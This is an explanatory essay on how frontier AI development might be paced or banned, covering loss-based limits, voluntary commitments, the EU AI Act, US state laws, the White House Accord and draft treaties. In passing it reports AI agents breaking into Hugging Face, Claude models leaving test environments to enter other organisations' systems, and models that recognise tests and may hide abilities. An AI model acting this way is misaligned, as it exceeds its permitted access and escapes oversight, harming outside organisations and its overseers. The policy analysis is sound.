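On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed Pachocki's proposal, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
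|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 both have a perplexity of about 2.47, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

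OpenAI's figures suggest that this gap mattered for years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have held back very little of that progress. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so the same kind of limit would restrict much more today. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the curve's shape is an artefact, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

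Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains that a developer could, at almost no cost, alter a model's training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for rewards, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that developers could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train, and might then advance faster once the limit rose.

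A limit on loss could still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best of these models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, two years of ordinary progress would take nearly four years under a limit. But Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading companies, especially once a limit gives them a reason to put all their effort into later training, so he treats halving the rate of progress as the most a limit would achieve.

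Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more closely related to the actual dangers than loss is, but they are harder to define. Anthropic, for example, had to rewrite its definition of automated research several times in 2026.

### From a measure to a rule

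Neither company has said at what loss developers should stop. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an obvious candidate, but nobody knows whether 0.70 is too high or too low. No one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a post Mowshowitz quotes. Loss also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, so it can't by itself show when AI has become too capable "relative to people". The milestone for monitoring also needs a definition.

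Another obstacle is that companies measure loss on different text and split it into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total negative log-probability of 225. If one company splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.125. A ban on going below 1.0 would stop the first company and let the second continue. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this example, but the companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on. An outside body could keep such a text secret and run the tests itself, which would also make them harder to game.

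oaoage reports that Kaplan thinks outsiders can currently compare only the slopes of the companies' curves. That may be enough to limit how fast each company's loss falls, which would fit pacing better than a fixed ceiling would. But the leading company would keep its lead, so the others would have little reason to agree.

Under OpenAI's proposal, each developer would judge for itself whether it had reached a limit or met the milestone, as it does with its own safety policy. Amodei's proposed agency would provide an outside judgment, but only if legislators create it.

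Amodei also warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A promise among AI companies not to build better models could look like such an agreement. Pachocki's version may carry less risk because each developer would adopt the limits individually. But a court might still see collusion if each did so on the understanding that the others would follow, so a statute or an official exemption would be safer.

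### Should companies set their own pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies design these rules at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public.

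Karpf's best point is that companies are likely to capture embedded evaluators who lack government backing. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the pay is equal, the money probably comes from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

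Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He now asks for a law and an agency that can block training, and says that following the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. Evaluators without legal power can be useful, as METR and Redwood Research showed when they found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But until a law passes, these evaluators need the company's consent. Karpf's objection to companies writing the terms of their own regulation also applies to a bill that Anthropic helps to draft. Legislators need the companies' technical knowledge, which is a reason to question the companies closely but not to let them choose the thresholds.

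### The doomed climber

Three philosophers have argued that safety measures can themselves be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall. It will only help her to fall from higher up, so a bystander should refuse. The argument about AI has the same four premises:

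- A safety failure will occur, where a failure means something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is implausible, and ask which premise to reject.

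A simple mathematical model illustrates how much depends on the first premise. In it, AI gains one unit of power each year, a failure in year t does t units of damage, and only the first failure counts. The model has two versions, one in which the danger never ends and one in which it ends after ten years, perhaps because researchers have solved the problem.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected damage if the danger never ends | Expected damage if it ends after ten years |
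|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 3.2 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 |

As the philosophers say, if the danger never ends, failure is certain and every improvement in safety increases the expected damage. If the danger ends after ten years, cutting the chance of failure from 25% to 15% does slight harm, but cutting it to 1% removes most of the expected damage. The argument is therefore a serious warning about mediocre safeguards that mainly encourage developers to go further, but a poor reason to reject very good ones.

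Cappelen and colleagues doubt that very good safeguards are achievable, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They also argue that safety needs precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random, so safety gets harder to perfect as the damage grows. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't show that a disaster is certain, and the table's first column of damage depends on that certainty.

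Cappelen and colleagues also consider measures that limit the damage from a failure. If the climber had handles fixed to the rock, she might climb higher, but she could grab one as she fell, and they grant that this could be a great idea. The nearest equivalents for AI are containment and automatic shutdown. Another reply is that people learn from failures. They answer that the same reasoning applies to each later climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that people do learn. It hurt nobody and was far less severe than what they define as a failure, yet it led OpenAI to extend its monitoring and helped to persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down.

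Pacing mainly challenges the third premise. A bystander who hands a climber chalk but also ties her to a short rope has not helped her fall from higher up. A limit on capability works the same way if it holds. OpenAI's version raises the limit each time developers demonstrate better safeguards, so a monitoring system that passes the test and fails later would fail with a more powerful model.

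## Laws and government agreements

Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency could block a training run. No American agency had that power in late 2026, but governments had been writing rules for frontier models since 2024, first as voluntary commitments and later as laws. The rules differ most in how early they apply. Some require safeguards before a developer trains a model, some require them before release, and others require only a published plan for managing the risk.

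### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

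Taken literally, this promise is one of the strictest rules AI companies have accepted, because it covers development as well as release. In practice, each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and faces no penalty for breaking the promise. The commitments call for a risk assessment before release but only "as appropriate" before and during training, so a company could train a model and discover afterwards that it should not have. Some signatories never published a framework, and Williams and Freund counted only 12 companies with one in 2026.

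Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The third version, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. When a model reaches a level, Google writes a safety case, which an internal body must find adequate before the model's general release. Models that could greatly speed up AI research need the same review before large-scale use inside Google. Training can continue, with stronger protection for the weights. In the February 2025 version, Google also wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

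Meta's framework of February 2025 followed the Seoul wording more closely. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of several listed catastrophes, Meta rates the risk critical and stops development until it can reduce the risk. If the model would help significantly but not be enough by itself, Meta keeps it in-house. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that gives no more help than a rival's would not be rated critical, however dangerous both are, so the threshold rises as the rest of the industry advances.

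In August 2025 xAI, now part of SpaceX, said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check these numerical limits easily, which is an advantage over Google's and Meta's descriptions. But a model that lied 49% of the time on the honesty test would pass it, and both limits apply only at release.

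### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

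The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. It leaves that to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Providers that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that they do.

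Under the safety chapter, a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable in several steps:

- It identifies the systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
- For each of these, it defines measurable tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what its models have reached, and the provider must estimate when a model will get there.
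- It tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for faulty tests and failing safeguards.
- It continues to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Under the Code, if a model's risks are unacceptable or soon will be, the provider must act before going further. It can add safeguards, restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it, and must then assess the risks again. The provider still writes the tiers and makes the first judgement, but it must give the Commission's AI Office its framework and, when it releases a model, a detailed report with its reasons. This lets a regulator examine how the provider is carrying out the Seoul promise. Most providers also need outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

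The Code applies during development, but it mostly requires lighter checks at points the provider chooses. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market. The Act also largely exempts research on models not yet on the market. The OpenAI research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so the Act probably would not have covered it at all.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly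 it will use them.

### Four American state laws

In the United States, the states acted before Congress. California's legislature passed the most demanding bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The later laws mainly require developers to publish plans and follow them.

| Law | Status | Developers with the main duties | What has to be ready, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Security, a way to shut down and a safety protocol before training; safeguards against catastrophe before release |
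| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | A published framework that the developer must follow, and a report on each new model by its release |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A published framework that the developer must follow |
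| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

SB 1047 would have required safeguards at two stages. Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down fully and promptly, and write a protocol for testing whether it was dangerous. Before releasing the model or using it for anything but testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have barred the developer from going ahead if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

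The developer would have made the first judgement under SB 1047 too, but the state's attorney general could have challenged it in court. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

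Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Later models partly support his first objection. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, these models are not legally "frontier models" in California, however capable they are. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is more likely to cover them.

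Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to write a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are good enough and handle dangers from using their models internally. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A developer that violates its framework or makes misleading statements about the risks can be fined up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

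The law makes a company's safety policy binding while it is in effect. A developer may change its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore legally drop its promise to pause, provided that it met this requirement. If it had left the promise in its policy but broken it, the attorney general could have sued.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack qualified.

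In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Before signing the bill in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is still much shorter than California's.

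Illinois brought back independent audits, a part of SB 1047 that the other two states had left out. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Audits are the best available answer to the problem of companies reporting on themselves. A competent auditor should find failures like the long gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers. But an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can do little about a framework that allows too much.

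The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the main duties to apply, earns in about 17 and a half hours. A much larger company would earn it in minutes. The EU's 3% fine equals about 11 days of revenue for any company above the minimum size. If breaking a rule brought a major release forward by two weeks, only the EU fine would be close to the likely gain, and only if the company expected to get caught. Lawsuits, bad publicity and fines for repeated violations still give American developers reasons to comply.

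### The White House Accord

President Trump signed a voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia on 29 September 2026, four days after OpenAI halted training for the second time that year. The agreement, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not machines far beyond human ability, because Trump signed an order the same day to replace the older term with the new one, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

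The text runs to two pages, including a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company must set up four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
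- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause on hacking with recent disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

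The Accord applies earlier in development than the state laws because it expects controls to operate during training. A company that followed it would have been running monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the Accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop and no minimum standard for the controls. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. The company also chooses the auditor, so Karpf's worry about captured evaluators also applies.

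Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. The Accord's text is consistent with either view, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

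For two months the promises had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on a schedule. Stan (2026) sets it out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By the end of December 2026, each company will set up its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls.
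- By the end of January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will try to convene its board committee to check whether it is keeping to the Accord.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which commits the companies to the minimum standards but says only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The sequence is also slightly odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit.

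The agreement is still voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a news report that calls it "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company would face no penalty for missing a deadline. Because the deadlines are public, a missed one would be easy to see. But they are also easier to meet than a promise to make a model safe, since a company can hire an auditor by December 31 whatever the state of its safeguards.

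### The Senate bill blocked the same day

Earlier on the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He sought unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

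The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

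This rule mainly governs release, and it would have lengthened at least one recent delay. If OpenAI had first given the board access to Astra on 7 August, when it announced the delay, the earliest it could have released the model would have been 21 September, 18 days after the actual release. A government body would also have had time to examine the safeguards, instead of OpenAI deciding by itself that they were sufficient.

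Cruz argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and presented AI as a race with China. The concern about concentrated power is reasonable, because a board that can keep a product off the market could favour some companies or give in to political pressure. But courts could review the board's decisions, and Warner described his bill as "as pared down as possible". Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored it, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders.

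Support for binding rules did not follow party lines exactly. Roll Call reports that the Republican Josh Hawley, in an article published that day, called for mandatory testing before release, and Cruz said he was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But talks between the parties had already stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November election. After the White House lunch, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

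*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from those negotiations that shows what a compromise might contain: a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws. With the blocking power, the law would be much stricter than anything in California or New York. But if Congress kept only the override and a general duty of care, developers could lose their current specific obligations, including the Illinois audits, and face very little new supervision.

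### Publishing a plan or meeting a standard

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that nobody knows enough about AI safety to write fixed standards into law. In 2025, Newsom's expert group on frontier AI similarly recommended that California start with transparency, outside checks and incident reporting. Anthropic's experience supports the argument. The company couldn't tell when its models had crossed its biological threshold, and it changed its definition of automated research several times in a few months. A legislature that had copied Anthropic's 2023 thresholds would have had to keep amending them or enforce tests that no longer measured the danger.

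Fixed standards can also be too strict or too lax. The NIH's 1976 rules delayed gene-splicing experiments that were probably safe. The NIH could correct those rules fairly easily because they were guidelines, whereas an outdated statute can stay in force for years. Disclosure does less harm if the danger proves to be exaggerated, and it produces the records needed to write better standards. It also lets employees, journalists and courts compare what a company does with what it promised.

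The main objection to requiring published plans is that publishing a plan does not by itself stop a developer from doing anything dangerous. Under SB 53, a developer could publish a framework that permits it to release a model with a high risk of catastrophe, follow that framework, and comply with the law. Strict rules expose a developer to lawsuits more than vague ones do, so the law may encourage developers to write vague rules. Disclosure also works only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had raised its estimate of one risk, but its customers did not have to do anything about it.

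A ban on release also leaves some risks uncovered. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an older article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that tests before release come too late or miss too much. Dangerous abilities may appear only after release, when users give a model new tools or train it further. In one study it cites, removing a model's safeguards cost as little as $200. An advanced model might also recognise a test and hide its abilities, and thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release. Several of these warnings are better supported now than when the article appeared. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, and the model that did most of the damage in July was one the company had not yet released.

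CFG concludes that governments should define which systems are too dangerous to build and require guarantees of safety before development starts. The objection that the science is immature is strongest against this proposal. No developer can honestly guarantee how a model will behave before training it, and OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet produce a full safety case even for an existing model. Applied strictly, the proposal would effectively ban frontier training until the science improves, and some supporters of an international treaty openly defend such a ban.

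Some safeguards, including those SB 1047 would have required before training, don't depend on predicting what a model will do. A company can protect its weights and build a reliable way to shut a model down without knowing how dangerous the model will be, and an inspector can test both. A law requiring a working shutdown before training might have led someone to find the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before it failed in September 2026. Such a law would not have needed a threshold for dangerous capability.

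## Proposals to ban superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Company policies and state laws mostly let a developer continue unless something shows that its model is dangerous. Some scientists and politicians want the opposite default for superintelligence, so that nobody may build it until there is good evidence that it would be safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, because development then continues under the first kind of rule and stops under the second. Such a ban goes much further than pacing. It resembles the proposed ban on mirror life, but apparently nobody is trying to make mirror bacteria, while several very rich companies openly aim to build superintelligence.

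### A pause with a date and a ban without one

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and more public money for safety research.

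The Future of Life Institute publicised support for the letter from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Elon Musk also signed, and less than four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. None of the leading developers paused. Governments later adopted some of the policies in the letter, but it is hard to know how much the letter influenced them.

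The pause would have been difficult to apply in any case. The letter applied it to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) applied it to models "larger" than GPT-4. Power and size are different measures, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. The letter also did not specify what would happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

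The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will happen "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

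The Statement sets stricter conditions than the 2023 letter for resuming development, but requires less to stop now. It concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could keep training better models until it was about to reach that level, though it might not be able to tell when it was that close. The Statement did not stop any developer, but later campaigners adopted its two conditions. In the organisers' own poll, 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo, as Mowshowitz notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

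### The draft international agreement

A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) described how such a prohibition might operate. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wrote the paper. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the MIRI draft is much more detailed.

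It defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that or reliably predict its abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the computing power, chips and new methods a developer needs. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their purpose.

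| Computing operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² for a training run | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ for a training run | Developer submits all code and data beforehand, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ for a training run | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

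The ceiling on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ceiling allows, and training gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. Anyone can download both models. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models. Reinforcement learning counts toward the ceiling, so a developer could not evade it by shifting compute there from pretraining, as it could with a limit on loss.

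Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the ceiling. The draft bans any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 could perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about a week to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore makes it fairly hard to exceed the ceiling secretly, but people could still hide some of the smaller runs that require approval.

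Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. At first, inspectors would need physical access to check whether a facility was training a new model or running an old one. Meanwhile, engineers would try to build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

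### Why the draft restricts research as well

A limit on computing power would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. To keep up, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and after that governments would have to monitor home computers. A single invention can also reduce the operations needed suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut them by a factor of 7.2.

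The draft therefore prohibits research that would improve general-purpose models or undermine verification, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The authors call this restriction "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it. They think governments could enforce it by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

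This part of the plan has become less workable because AI models now do a growing share of AI research, and an interviewer cannot easily find out what a team of models has been doing on a computer that its owner may legally use. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. A government that wanted the agreement now would probably need to add controls on running the strongest models.

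### Who would run it, and at what cost

The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that could later admit other members. Either country could veto a decision by the technical body that runs the inspections. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If these measures failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. These could include sabotage or force, so enforcing the agreement carries a risk of war.

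The authors concede several other costs. The agreement would

- give up some of the benefits of more capable AI;
- end the American lead;
- risk exposing secrets to inspectors;
- impose losses on industry and financial markets;
- create powers over chips and researchers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

They reply to the last point that the present course is worse, because a company that controlled an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, the surveillance would do a lot of harm and provide little protection.

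Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet want such an agreement, so they propose introducing it in stages. Countries would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as support grew. Arms control has often developed this way. But they also warn that chips will spread and algorithms will improve in the meantime, so the limits in the last stage might no longer be enough by the time governments were ready to adopt them.

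### Bills and campaigns in 2026

Public interest rose sharply in September 2026. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced on 9 September that he had resigned over the risk of human extinction, and that the heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown.

The day before Coxon's announcement, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The government declined (Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026)). When a member of the House of Lords asked about international rules, a minister did not mention a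 ban and replied that Britain regulates most AI at the point of use and shares information about frontier models with its partners (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, and six days after the announcement he published the voluntary White House Accord instead.

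The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a problem even for people who want a ban. It includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale fit this description, and the bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. MIRI's definition has the opposite problem, because by the time anyone could be sure that a system met it, enforcement would come too late.

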